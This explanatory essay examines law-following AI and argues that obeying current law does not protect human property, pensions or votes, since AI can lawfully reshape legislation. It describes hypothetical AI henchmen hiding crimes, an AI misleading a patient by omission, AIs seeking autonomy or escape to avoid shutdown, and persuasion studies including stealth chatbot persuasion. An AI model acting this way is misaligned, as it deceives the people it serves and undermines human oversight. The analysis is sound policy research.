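# Law-Following AI and Human Entitlements When Lawmaking Power Shifts

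## What law-following AI is and what it is meant to protect

Law-following AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that refuses illegal orders and refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The proposal concerns AI agents, which answer questions but also act through a computer by sending messages, moving money, writing software and filing documents. In *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article in the Fordham Law Review, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that the law should require AI agents used in high-stakes work, above all in government, to be law-following.

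The article's stated concern is life, liberty and the rule of law. Some people also hope that if machines obey the law, humans will keep their property, income and political rights even after machines have taken over most of the work. Whether that hope is sound depends on which law the machines obey. In this proposal, it is roughly the law in force when they act.

### Loyal agents and henchmen

O'Keefe and colleagues start from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of someone else, called the principal. An AI agent is loyal if it consistently follows its principal's instructions and acts for the principal's benefit. Loyalty alone does not determine whether the agent will commit a crime when the principal orders one, or when a crime would be the quickest way to do the job. A law-following agent refuses, whereas an "AI henchman" commits the crime if doing so serves the principal,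 all things considered.

An AI henchman would still obey many laws, but it would have no reluctance to break the law as such. The paper compares it to a drug smuggler who obeys the speed limit because a traffic stop would be far worse for him than losing a few minutes. An AI henchman would also be better at crime than most human accomplices. It has no selfish reason to testify against its principal in exchange for a lighter sentence, its memory may be erasable, and it could hide its offences even from the principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. The paper predicts a market for such agents, since every refusal has some downside for the user.

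The article's greatest concern is AI agents working for government. A human official who breaks the law risks prison, a lawsuit or disgrace, and a soldier has a duty to disobey a plainly unlawful order, but none of this deters software. In one of the article's imagined cases, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election orders a team of military cyber agents to kill the rival candidate, and the agents take control of the candidate's self-driving bus and steer it off a bridge. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds less dramatic examples. Agents at the tax authority could pick political opponents for audit and leave no record of the choice, and agents working for the police could break into citizens' phones in violation of the Constitution.

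In the most carefully worked-out case, a prison warden fakes a doctor's note so that a prisoner goes without medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can bring a civil rights claim against a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent in the warden's place does the same thing, the prisoner has no remedy, because the agent is not a "person" who can be sued under the statute, the state has immunity, and the medical staff were themselves deceived.

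The broader argument behind these cases is about tyranny. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and clerks to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. A government that replaces them with henchmen removes that obstacle.

These thought experiments show what could happen but not how likely it is. Their legal premise has held up fairly well, though. In August 2025, more than forty scholars met at the University of Cambridge to discuss law-following AI, a name that now covers the technology, the policy of requiring it and the research into both. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that participants disagreed about whether lawsuits and insurance could keep private companies' AI agents within the law, but few disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters its human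 staff.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's policy proposals follow that division. They insist that AI agents used for surveillance, investigation, prosecution, policing and imprisonment be law-following, and suggest that the US Congress make funding conditional on an agency demonstrating that its AI agents obey the law before it deploys them. They take no strong position on private users.

### Which laws, and in what sense an AI can break them

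O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask an agent to obey every law perfectly. They care most about central parts of constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), and much less about jaywalking. They also accept that an agent may sometimes have to take a legal risk because the law is often unclear. Participants at the Cambridge workshop also favored some leniency because people resent perfect enforcement even of rules they approve of, such as traffic laws, and because legislators often write rules assuming that nobody will enforce them to the letter.

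Present law places duties on persons, and an AI agent is not a person, so strictly speaking it cannot break the law. The article therefore proposes a new category, the "legal actor", which has duties but need not have any rights. Some workshop participants feared that this category would draw attention away from the companies that build the systems. Others thought duties without rights unworkable, since a fair hearing on whether an agent broke the law might require giving it counsel and an appeal. In the workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues concede the second point but still expect agents to need far fewer rights than most legal persons have.

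A simpler route is to build the agent to behave as the law would require of a human in its position, whether or not the law formally applies to it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes this option in a survey of legal alignment, the wider field that uses legal rules, methods and institutions to guide AI behaviour. Law-following AI belongs to the part of that field that tries to align AI with the content of the law. Other researchers borrow judges' methods of interpretation, for instance to work out what a vague instruction such as "respect privacy" requires in a given case. Others use legal relationships as models, such as the one in which a trustee owes a duty of loyalty to a beneficiary.

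### Why law rather than the developer's values

AI researchers call a system intent-aligned if it reliably does what its principal intends. Some principals intend harm, so most researchers want a further constraint that the principal cannot switch off. They usually propose a set of ethical values, which in practice the company that builds the system chooses. O'Keefe and colleagues think this invites justified suspicion. They cite Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 produced racially diverse pictures when asked for German soldiers from 1943, reinforcing a widespread belief that AI products reflect the politics of the people who build them.

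Proponents of law-following AI argue that law is a better source of constraints than ethics, mainly because it is more legitimate. In a republic, elected representatives make law, usually after winning broad agreement, and independent courts can strike it down if it violates fundamental rights. Law is also easier to find, because lawyers agree that they should look in the constitution, statutes, regulations and decided cases, while ethics has no comparable list of sources. Legal rules tend to be clearer than moral maxims. When people disagree about what a legal rule means, a court can settle the question authoritatively, which no institution can do for a moral dispute.

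Of the four reasons, legitimacy is the one that separates law worth obeying from mere orders, and it depends on how the law is made. Even a dictator's decrees can be clear and easy to find, and the dictator's judges can settle any dispute about them. Kolt and colleagues explicitly base their case on democratic societies governed by the rule of law. None of the four reasons guarantees that the content of the law will be good for any particular person.

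O'Keefe and colleagues say that aligning agents to law may not be enough and that agents may also need to reason morally. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient. They hold that a robustly aligned system would refuse to carry out laws supporting genocide or slavery. That refusal must rest on something other than a disposition to follow domestic law, and they mention international human rights as one possible basis. They also worry that a system that picks which laws to follow could itself erode the rule of law.

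In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) accepts the legal side of the proposal but questions whether developers can train AI to follow the law reliably, and whether lawful conduct is any easier to instil than values.

### How an agent finds out what the law is

Earlier legal scholars mostly assumed that each rule would have to be translated into computer code before a machine could follow it. This limited the idea of law-following AI to a small, fixed set of commands. Language models removed that limit because they can process statutes and judgments written in ordinary language.

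An agent facing a legal question would first work out which jurisdiction's law applies, which may depend on where it operates, where its user is or where the people affected live. It would then find the relevant statutes and cases, apply them to the facts and check whether anything has changed. If the case is hard, it would also consult a human lawyer or a specialised legal AI system. Kolt and colleagues suggest giving the agent a regularly updated legal database for each jurisdiction to search while it works. Where the law is unsettled, the agent might have to predict how a court would rule, which raises further problems about the power of courts.

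The legal skill this requires has improved quickly. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, but language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. According to the Cambridge workshop report, GPT-3.5's best grade on law school exams in 2022 was a B, whereas OpenAI's later o3 model received several A+ grades. Both models are now well behind the frontier. However, most existing tests measure only how competent a model is at law, not whether it is disposed to obey it.

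O'Keefe and colleagues want the agent to follow the law in general, rather than a list of laws updated from time to time, so that its obligations change whenever the law does. Kolt and colleagues count this as an advantage because legislatures and courts "automatically" update what the agent must follow through their ordinary work of enacting, amending, repealing and reinterpreting laws. An agent trained in one year would not go on enforcing a rule that parliament abolished the next. The databases and tests would need constant maintenance, but nobody would have to decide again what the agent should obey.

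Developers have gone part of the way towards this. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, included instructions for them to comply with applicable laws and not to engage in illegal activity. One of the many principles in Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models was to choose the response least associated with illegal or fraudulent activity. These published instructions do not establish how the models behave. Kolt and colleagues judge that current systems are not, in general, designed to comply with the law.

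### What makes a rule valid, and what people hold under it

An agent that obeys the law needs a way to tell a law from something that only looks like one. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of the difference. On his view, a legal system contains primary rules, which tell people what they must or must not do, and secondary rules, which determine how people make, change and apply the primary rules.

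For example, a residents' association in a block of flats might have one rule against leaving bicycles in the hallway and another that lets a majority of residents change the house rules at a meeting announced two weeks ahead. If the chair simply pins up a notice banning dogs, the notice binds nobody, even if the ban is sensible. If a majority votes for the ban at a properly announced meeting, it is valid, even if it is petty and aimed at the one household that owns a dog. Residents can also use this procedure to change the procedure itself, for instance by voting to require a two-thirds majority for future changes.

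States work in much the same way, with parliaments, signatures and constitutional courts in place of the meeting. Officials usually ask whether the right body passed a measure in the right way, though philosophers still argue over whether a monstrously unjust statute is law at all. From here on, "current law" means all the rules that are valid at the moment of acting, including every amendment and reinterpretation up to that moment.

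An entitlement is something a person holds under existing rules. For example, property law lets the owner of a house live in it, sell it and keep strangers out. A pension is a claim to future payments, and rules set the starting age, how the amount is calculated and who must pay. A vote is a power to take part in choosing a government, and electoral law sets the conditions for holding it.

A law-following agent would protect all three against many unlawful acts. It would refuse to forge a deed to the house, divert money from the pension fund or strike a qualified voter off the register without legal authority. To do so, it has to check what the person is entitled to under the law in force that day. If parliament has validly raised the pension age from 67 to 70, the agent will follow the law by rejecting a claim from a 68-year-old.

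## Why obeying current law does not hold entitlements in place

The 68-year-old whose pension claim the agent rejects has lost something the law used to give them, even though nobody broke a rule. Such losses are a problem for anyone who hopes that lawful machines will keep humans secure once human work is worth little. The economist Robin Hanson expressed that hope in his blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, which compares life among far more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to offer their new neighbours, so they mostly need the neighbours to be law-abiding enough to respect their property. Hanson argues that if the robots use the same law among themselves and with humans, human "retirement income" should buy a comfortable place in a very rich world.

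A retiree abroad also depends on what the country's law will be in thirty years, and usually has no vote there.

### The argument step by step

Let L(t) be the law in force at time t, and P(t) be all the acts L(t) permits. The objection has four premises.

1. At time t, a law-following agent avoids only the acts that are illegal under L(t). Everything in P(t) remains open to it.
2. P(t) includes lawful ways of influencing lawmaking, such as drafting bills, lobbying legislators and arguing cases in court.
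3. This influence can change the law, so that a given entitlement exists under L(t) but no longer exists under L(t+1).
4. At time t+1 the agent obeys L(t+1), and if its work requires it, the agent helps to carry out the change.

It follows that the entitlement can vanish without the agent ever breaking its constraint.

The first and last premises restate the design that O'Keefe and colleagues propose. The second premise holds wherever the law lets people and companies lobby and does not forbid using AI to do so. The third is empirical, and its strength depends on how much influence AI systems can gain over legislatures and courts.

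The conclusion follows because the constraint requires each act at time t to belong to P(t) but places no condition on the resulting law. L(t+1) depends on what the agents do, what everyone else does, and the rules for making law (Hart's secondary rules), which are themselves part of L(t). An entitlement is therefore safe only if no series of lawful acts leads to a law without it.

Cullen O'Keefe set out an early version of the proposal in a 2022 forum post, *Law-Following AI 1*. A commenter suggested that an agent should treat illegal acts the way a chess program treats illegal moves, by never considering them. This illustrates the first premise well. But such an agent could still act against other people's interests, just as a chess program can legally take its opponent's queen. And in law, unlike in chess, some legal acts change the rules.

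In *What are the challenges and problems with programming law-breaking constraints into AGI?*, a 2020 forum thread, Michael St. Jules suggested that an AI could also predict whether it will break laws that do not exist yet, including laws passed in response to its own actions. An act would then have to belong to both P(t) and P(t+1). This would stop an agent from rushing to do something just before parliament bans it. It would not protect the pension or the house, because the later law permits taking them. To protect an entitlement, the agent would have to look back to an earlier law, and a law-following agent has no reason to do that.

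Sincerely accepting the law does not hold entitlements in place either. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, considers agents that take what Hart called the internal point of view, accepting law as a standard for their conduct instead of just avoiding penalties. Such an agent might respect the spirit of a statute as well as its letter, and so avoid exploiting many loopholes. But accepting a legal system includes accepting its rules for changing the law, and legislators who sincerely accept the system amend statutes all the time.

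### A lawful tax that takes most of a fortune

Suppose a parliament enacts a tax of 5 per cent a year on everything a person or company owns, at the same rate for every owner. A retired woman has $1 million in a fund that earns 4 per cent a year. (Ignore inflation.) In the first year the fund grows to $1,040,000 and she pays $52,000 in tax, which leaves $988,000. Each further year multiplies what is left by the same factor:

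0.95 × 1.04 = 0.988

After a century, the fund is worth about 30 per cent of its starting value (0.988^100 ≈ 0.30), so her heirs have roughly $300,000. Without the tax they would have had about $50 million. These figures also assume that the family never spends any of the money. If they spend 2 per cent of the fund each year after paying the tax, about $40,000 remains.

All these payments are lawful, and the tax is neutral on its face because the statute does not mention humans or machines. But it shrinks the wealth of anyone who earns a return of less than about 5.3 per cent a year. A company run by AI systems that earns 10 per cent on its capital pays the same tax and still grows by 4.5 per cent a year, which multiplies its wealth about 82 times in a century. If the company and the family started with equal wealth, the family would end the century with less than half a per cent of their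 combined wealth, even if it spent nothing.

Law-following agents at the tax authority would value the fund correctly and collect what is due. The woman's own financial agent, also law-following, could look for lawful exemptions but would refuse to hide the money.

An agent with moral limits on top of its legal ones might not object either. Kolt and colleagues firmly rule out obeying laws that support genocide or slavery, but they leave open whether AI should uphold tax laws that mainly harm a minority too politically weak to challenge them. The tax in this example could easily be such a law. A parliament could also have ordinary reasons for passing it, such as paying for hospitals or reducing inequality. An agent that refused to collect it would need its own theory of fair taxation and would have to put that theory above an elected parliament. Law-following AI was meant to avoid this kind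 of rule by developers' values.

### How the objection developed

A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2*, another post on Hanson's blog, raised an early doubt about his view, pointing out that property ownership is itself "a social/political convention". A convention can change without anyone violating it.

The discussion below O'Keefe's 2022 post came closer to the full argument. O'Keefe saw it as a strength that law can be changed, because people can change the rules if an AI misjudges what they want. A critic replied with the case of a patient who asks an AI to cure their cancer. The AI could tell the patient about a drug that works, or it could mention only mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a mind into a computer, expecting the patient to change the rules to allow it. The critic did not want an AI whose every plan began with "persuade humans to make everything legal". In this example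 the "law" is just a text that the patient can edit, and the AI misleads the patient by not mentioning the drug. The same tactic could work on a legislature that relies on AI for advice.

In later forum comments, AI systems change the law by voting rather than by persuading humans. One commenter imagined AI systems as citizens who soon form a supermajority, elect an AI to every office and amend the constitution to impose a 100 per cent tax on wealth. Another imagined an economy of AIs that are indifferent to humans and vote for taxes on land and other property so high that humans can no longer afford to live. Neither commenter estimated how likely these sketches are. Both scenarios require AI systems to have the vote, whereas an all-human legislature could pass the 5 per cent tax on AI advice. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs would have good reasons to leave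 human property alone, but even he concedes in passing that a law against expropriation can be changed.

Kolt's article develops this objection from the phrase "law taming code", which the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig used to describe how law could bring the internet under control. The idea assumes that law comes from outside the thing it controls. Kolt argues that using law to steer AI becomes "dizzyingly circular" as AI systems write more of both the code and the law. The survey by Kolt and colleagues compares this to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the body that regulates it.

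AI systems have already helped write rules for AI on a small scale. Kolt notes that several Claude models and five employees helped write Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude, and that the models often supplied first drafts. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked AI agents to write a constitution for AI agents. The result included rules on the agents' replication and self-modification, and on a machine equivalent of "consent" to changes in an agent's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Neither text is law, and in both cases people invited the models to take part. But the experiment shows that AI agents, when asked to write their own rules, may raise the question of whether humans should need permission to alter the agents.

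Kolt is concerned more broadly about "legal disempowerment", the gradual loss of people's ability to take part in their own legal system. AI systems might produce new rules faster than people can learn them, or write judgments whose reasoning people cannot follow. This could happen even if no AI were hostile to humans. People would then find it harder to resist the removal of an entitlement, since someone who cannot understand a bill is unlikely to organise against it.

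It may be hard to have law-following AI without some of this risk, because an agent that can work out what the law requires has most of the skills needed to draft legislation well. A commenter on *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI alignment strategy* saw a conflict between getting AI to understand the law and preventing AI from shaping it.

### Who would want to change the law

The four premises show that an entitlement could disappear, but not that anyone would have a reason to remove it. An agent can obey the law without having any preference about what the law should be. If neither the agents nor the people who control them want to take human property or pensions, the danger may never arise.

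In the simplest case, the motive to change the law comes from people. Suppose the owners of a large company tell their AI agents to draft a bill that moves taxes from company profits to household savings, and to secure the votes for it. Each part of the order is lawful, so a loyal, law-following agent does the work. A government can do the same with more power. O'Keefe and colleagues list as an unsolved problem that law-following AI may support the rule of law in a republic but "rule by law" in an autocracy, where the ruler's commands are the law.

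AI systems might also have motives of their own. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a forum essay, argues that AIs whose goals differ from those of their human controllers would want more autonomy, because the controllers can modify them or shut them down. Such AIs might try to escape or to persuade people to grant them broader legal rights. An AI that reliably obeyed the law would not escape illegally, but it could still campaign for those rights. In a more modest example from Kolt, an agent drafts lenient cryptocurrency rules because the existing ones hinder its own online transactions.

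The legal constraint may even strengthen an agent's motive to change the law. O'Keefe and colleagues expect law-following agents to have strong incentives to find legal ways to reach their goals, and they worry that agents will exploit gaps that lawmakers overlooked. If there is no gap, the agent's remaining legal option is to get the law changed. A henchman could break the rule instead, so it would have less need to repeal it.

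The strength of the motive depends on costs. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post responding to Hanson, begins by reasoning that, at first glance, a creature powerful enough to take a human's property will do so if the property, minus the cost of stealing it, is worth more to the creature than anything the human would produce with it. A law-following agent cannot steal, so the relevant cost is that of changing the law. AI lowers that cost if it makes drafting and lobbying cheaper.

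However, human voters do not always take what they could. The commenter who imagined the land taxes acknowledged that young people could gain by passing a law to seize the wealth of the retired, yet they do not. The commenter suggested that the young expect to retire one day, care about their parents, and would find it hard to organise against the accumulated power of the old. The commenter thought only the third reason was likely to restrain AIs, and not for long. That is a guess about the motives of systems that do not exist yet, and AIs trained to care about people would also have something like the second reason.

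Some entitlements might be lost without anyone intending it. *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023) warns of a "slow drift" in which many AI systems, without coordinating or having strong goals, nudge policy away from what citizens want. But drift alone is a poor explanation for a tax that works against human savers for a hundred years. Policy would probably keep moving in one direction only if somebody benefited. The obvious candidates are the firms that pay for the lobbying, and the paper notes that they have an incentive to supervise that lobbying less and less.

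### What law-following still prevents

People can lose an entitlement through illegal or legal acts, and designing AI agents to follow the law prevents many of the illegal ones. A law-following agent will not take part in theft, fraud or a coup. It also will not stuff ballot boxes or bribe legislators, which helps protect the lawmaking process itself. If an agent judges an act's legality by predicting how a court would rule, O'Keefe and colleagues say, it must not count on its own ability to intimidate the judge, hide evidence or persuade the president to pardon it.

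This protection is worth having even if the lawful routes stay open. A theft can be over before the victim notices, whereas a new tax usually requires a public bill, a debate and a vote, and opponents can try to stop it at each stage. Law-following AI makes human entitlements about as secure as the process for changing the law, which may be quite secure in a healthy democracy.

Human officials sometimes delay or refuse when asked to carry out a valid new law they find outrageous, and citizens sometimes disobey such laws. Kolt and colleagues call this possibility of resistance "a feature, not a bug" of law, and they warn that AI systems that never resisted would create new problems. A government that replaces its clerks and police with law-following agents gains protection against illegal orders, but it loses the reluctance that might have slowed a legal confiscation.

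### Putting the constitution first

Obeying the constitution above ordinary statutes would let the agent protect entitlements, but only for as long as the constitution keeps its present text and meaning. Where courts can strike down unconstitutional laws, a law-following agent would already put the constitution first, because a statute that violates it is not valid law. If the constitution forbids taking property without compensation, the agent might refuse to help with an uncompensated seizure even before a court has ruled.

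The constitution is part of L(t), however, and it can change too. If a legislature amends the property clause by the proper procedure, or the highest court decides that the clause never covered a certain kind of asset, an agent loyal to the constitution follows the new text or interpretation. Under this reply, entitlements depend on who can amend or interpret the constitution rather than on who can pass a statute. Those people are usually a smaller group, or need a larger majority, and some constitutions forbid certain amendments.

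The same problem arises outside law. One forum commenter, discussing the documents in which AI companies specify how their models should behave, noted that a model might follow whichever version the company had most recently signed. Whoever held the signing key could then replace the document whenever they chose, and a perfectly obedient model would follow the replacement.

O'Keefe's 2022 post suggests another possible safeguard. It defined law-following AI as complying with "human-originating rules", which suggests that an agent might disregard law made by AI systems. But if human legislators read AI-written briefings and then vote for an AI-drafted bill, the resulting statute still originates with humans, at least formally. To use the phrase as a safeguard, someone would have to decide how much of the work humans must do themselves. Nay raised the same difficulty about lobbying, asking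 when a helpful tool becomes a key input to lawmaking, and left it as an open legal question.

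## How AI could lawfully gain influence over legislatures

Legislatures routinely let outsiders write bills, argue for them and help elect the politicians who will vote on them. AI can do some of this work, and the law mostly treats its actions as those of the person or company that deployed it. The evidence so far is about people using AI for human aims. An AI system that sought to change the law for its own purposes could use most of the same channels, but this is an inference, because in the persuasion experiments researchers told the models what to promote.

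### Drafting bills and advising legislators

A drafter turns a policy aim into text that specifies who must do what, starting when, and with which exceptions. Kolt reports that a city government in Brazil used AI to draft a law about water meters in 2023. In 2025, the United Arab Emirates indicated that it planned to use AI to draft national laws. The US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to write regulations with AI, and regulations can bind the public without a new vote in Congress.

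Few rules prevent AI from gaining influence over legislatures. Only a member of the US Congress can introduce a bill, but anyone can write one, and lobbyists have long given members finished drafts. The main check on this influence is the legislature's vote. That check is weaker in the United Arab Emirates, where the federal assembly is only advisory.

A vote also checks only what the legislators notice. The 5 per cent wealth tax that slowly consumed a retired woman's savings could include a clause exempting "computing equipment in continuous productive use". That would spare an AI-run company much of the tax and leave her fund fully exposed. Legislators who had read a summary giving the rate and the expected revenue might never discuss the clause. A company could ask for such a clause, but a model might also add one unprompted, simply because many of the tax statutes in its training data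 favour business equipment.

Kolt worries about slants of this second kind. Most AI agents run on one of a few base models, so the same model could end up drafting bills for many legislatures and opinions for judges. Kolt calls the likely result a "legal monoculture", in which one model's biases appear in many laws at once. This could happen without anyone intending it, but the company that trains the model could also exploit it.

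Advice is harder to trace than drafting because a legislator's request and the briefing or recommended vote it produces often leave no public record. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Bribery statutes, which forbid buying a legislator's vote, do not forbid influencing it with a persuasive memo.

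We don't know how persuasive AI advice would be to a legislator, but in one study AI persuaded ordinary people more effectively than skilled humans did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the British policy issues they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. In text conversations, they moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

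The gap vanished when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and as briefly as the debaters did. Its advantage seems to come from delivering far more information in the same time (294 words per reply, against the debaters' 54). This matters more to a member with ten minutes before a vote than to a committee that spends months on a bill and has staff to check claims. Hackenburg and colleagues mention lobbying as one of the contests that access to the best AI could decide. They treat it as a separate danger that an AI with misaligned objectives could persuade the people responsible for auditing it.

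### Lobbying and mass participation

Lobbyists write letters, draft amendments and arrange meetings to advance a client's interests in pending bills. AI makes the writing cheap, so a company can afford to contest minor clauses that were never worth a lobbyist's fee. US federal law requires paid lobbyists to register and report their clients, but it does not cap what a client may spend. It also counts individuals as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying. A company that let software do most of its lobbying work might have no employee who qualifies as a lobbyist.

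Legislators also pay attention to how many constituents write to them, and regulators must consider public comments on proposed rules. A law-following AI would refuse to invent constituents, since that is fraud, but it could legally persuade real people to sign petitions, and AI is good at this. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked with British adults about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Participants counted as signatories only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, a conversation of about seven minutes about the petition raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

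The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the petition, and the conversations that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures. A legislator could therefore see a surge of support for a bill even though public opinion had hardly changed. However, the researchers paid participants, and signing a petition takes little effort.

### Persuading voters

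Votes change the law indirectly through elections, and sometimes directly in a referendum. Two large experiments published in December 2025 tested whether AI could persuade people about candidates and policies. Lin and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. According to Science in Poland, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. These shifts are roughly four times the measured effect of traditional advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told AFP in a report carried by The Star that about one respondent in ten switched their stated vote in similar experiments in Canada and Poland.

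*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the much larger companion study in *Science*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes and then rated it again. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o shifted opinion by 11.8 points relative to a control group. Conversations shifted opinion 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message written by the same model.

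Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. Training for persuasion could add more. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would persuade the listener most, then sent that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. A party or company can therefore build a persuasive system without a frontier laboratory's cooperation.

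The most persuasive settings also tended to produce more errors. When told to argue with facts, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. A law-following AI would not necessarily avoid these errors, since American courts have struck down several state laws against false campaign statements. California forbids using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about its artificial identity, but the rule does not stop an AI that is open about being artificial from trying to persuade voters.

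Much of the effect wears off. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of it remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the figure for the American election experiment at about a third. This fading is only a partial safeguard, because a statute passed during a brief majority stays in force until there are enough votes to repeal it.

A more serious doubt is whether voters would have these conversations outside a paid study. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with an assistant that 3,160 registered voters used in everyday life. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed one group's assistant to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified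 assistant for all eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. When attitudes are treated as a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, and the smaller figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered the argument, because their conversations gave the assistant no opportunity to raise it. Those who did encounter it changed their views little. People in the stealth group were also more likely to find the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it.

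The experiment by Velez and colleagues is the best evidence that a chatbot company could not quietly steer an electorate just by editing its model's instructions. They add that outsiders could catch an attempt by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers. But they gave the assistant restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade, which a determined company might do.

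The open conversations are less reassuring for anyone who relies on a legally guaranteed income. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the conversation moved supporters of basic income against it more (0.42 standard deviations) than it moved opponents towards it (0.22). A campaign would have difficulty getting people to talk. If 5 per cent of voters had a conversation with a 21-point effect, the result would move by about one point (0.05 × 21 = 1.05), enough to decide a close referendum but not a lopsided one.

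### Campaign money

Money pays for advertising and organisation, and it sometimes makes politicians fear a well-funded opponent. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, American companies have been allowed to spend unlimited amounts on election messages they do not coordinate with a candidate, though they still may not give directly to candidates for federal office. Other democracies often cap campaign spending.

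AI companies and their investors use this freedom to influence the law on AI. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours more safeguards. In both cases people spend money on human political aims, even if the resulting statutes determine what AI systems may do.

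Campaigns of all kinds also use AI to make their ads. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that spending on such ads was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 election cycle, which must therefore have been below about $62,000. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the ads. By mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*).

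Disclosure rules have not kept up with AI campaign ads. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reports that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no notice that AI had helped to make them. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blame a patchwork of state laws. The spending totals show how fast campaigns adopted AI, but not whether it won votes. AI-made ads are one-way messages, which did worse than conversation in the *Science* experiments.

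### Legal personhood and votes for AI systems

So far, every channel needs a human or a company as the formal actor. Without legal personhood, an AI system cannot own the money it spends, register as a lobbyist or sue to defend its interests. There are ways around some of these limits. For example, Kolt points to online platforms where AI agents can hire humans to do things the agents cannot.

Some legal scholars want to give AI systems rights under private law, such as the right to make contracts, because they think this would encourage peaceful trade between AI systems and humans. Kolt fears this could backfire and compares AI systems to corporations, which cannot vote in national elections but, once the law recognised them, became powerful enough to shape it in their own interests. An AI system with similar rights could fund campaigns and hire lobbyists in its own name. A system with its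 own aims would gain most from this route, because it would no longer need to persuade or deceive an owner to get the money.

Giving AI systems the vote would be a much larger step. Software can be copied, and Kolt imagines billions of AI agents, whereas Americans cast roughly 155 million votes in the 2024 presidential election. If each copy had a vote, whoever could pay for the most copies would control the legislature. No country is close to allowing this, and a few US states, including Idaho and Utah, have passed statutes denying AI even legal personhood. Humans would have to pass the law granting the vote, so AI systems could get it only if they had already gained influence through one of the other channels.

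### When the state needs its citizens less

Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections are only part of the reason governments look after their people. States also depend on citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, police and clerks. Competing states needed educated workers and motivated armies, which pushed them to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator must avoid antagonising the population that supplies the army.

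AI could weaken each of these ties. If machines do most of the work, taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, and the government loses little revenue when citizens are badly educated or discontented. Automated police and weapons do not refuse orders, and surveillance can break up a protest before it begins. The closest existing parallel in the paper is the "rentier state", which relies on income from oil or similar sources, taxes its people lightly and buys the loyalty of its elites.

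Lawmaking could then change even if its procedures stayed the same. Citizens would still vote and parliaments would still pass statutes, but a government that cut pensions or civil liberties would face weaker consequences. Meanwhile, companies and ministries would have growing reasons to use the other channels, and more money to spend on them. This could happen even if no AI system sought power or wanted anything. The pressure comes from competition, because firms and governments that keep humans in the work fall behind those that do not.

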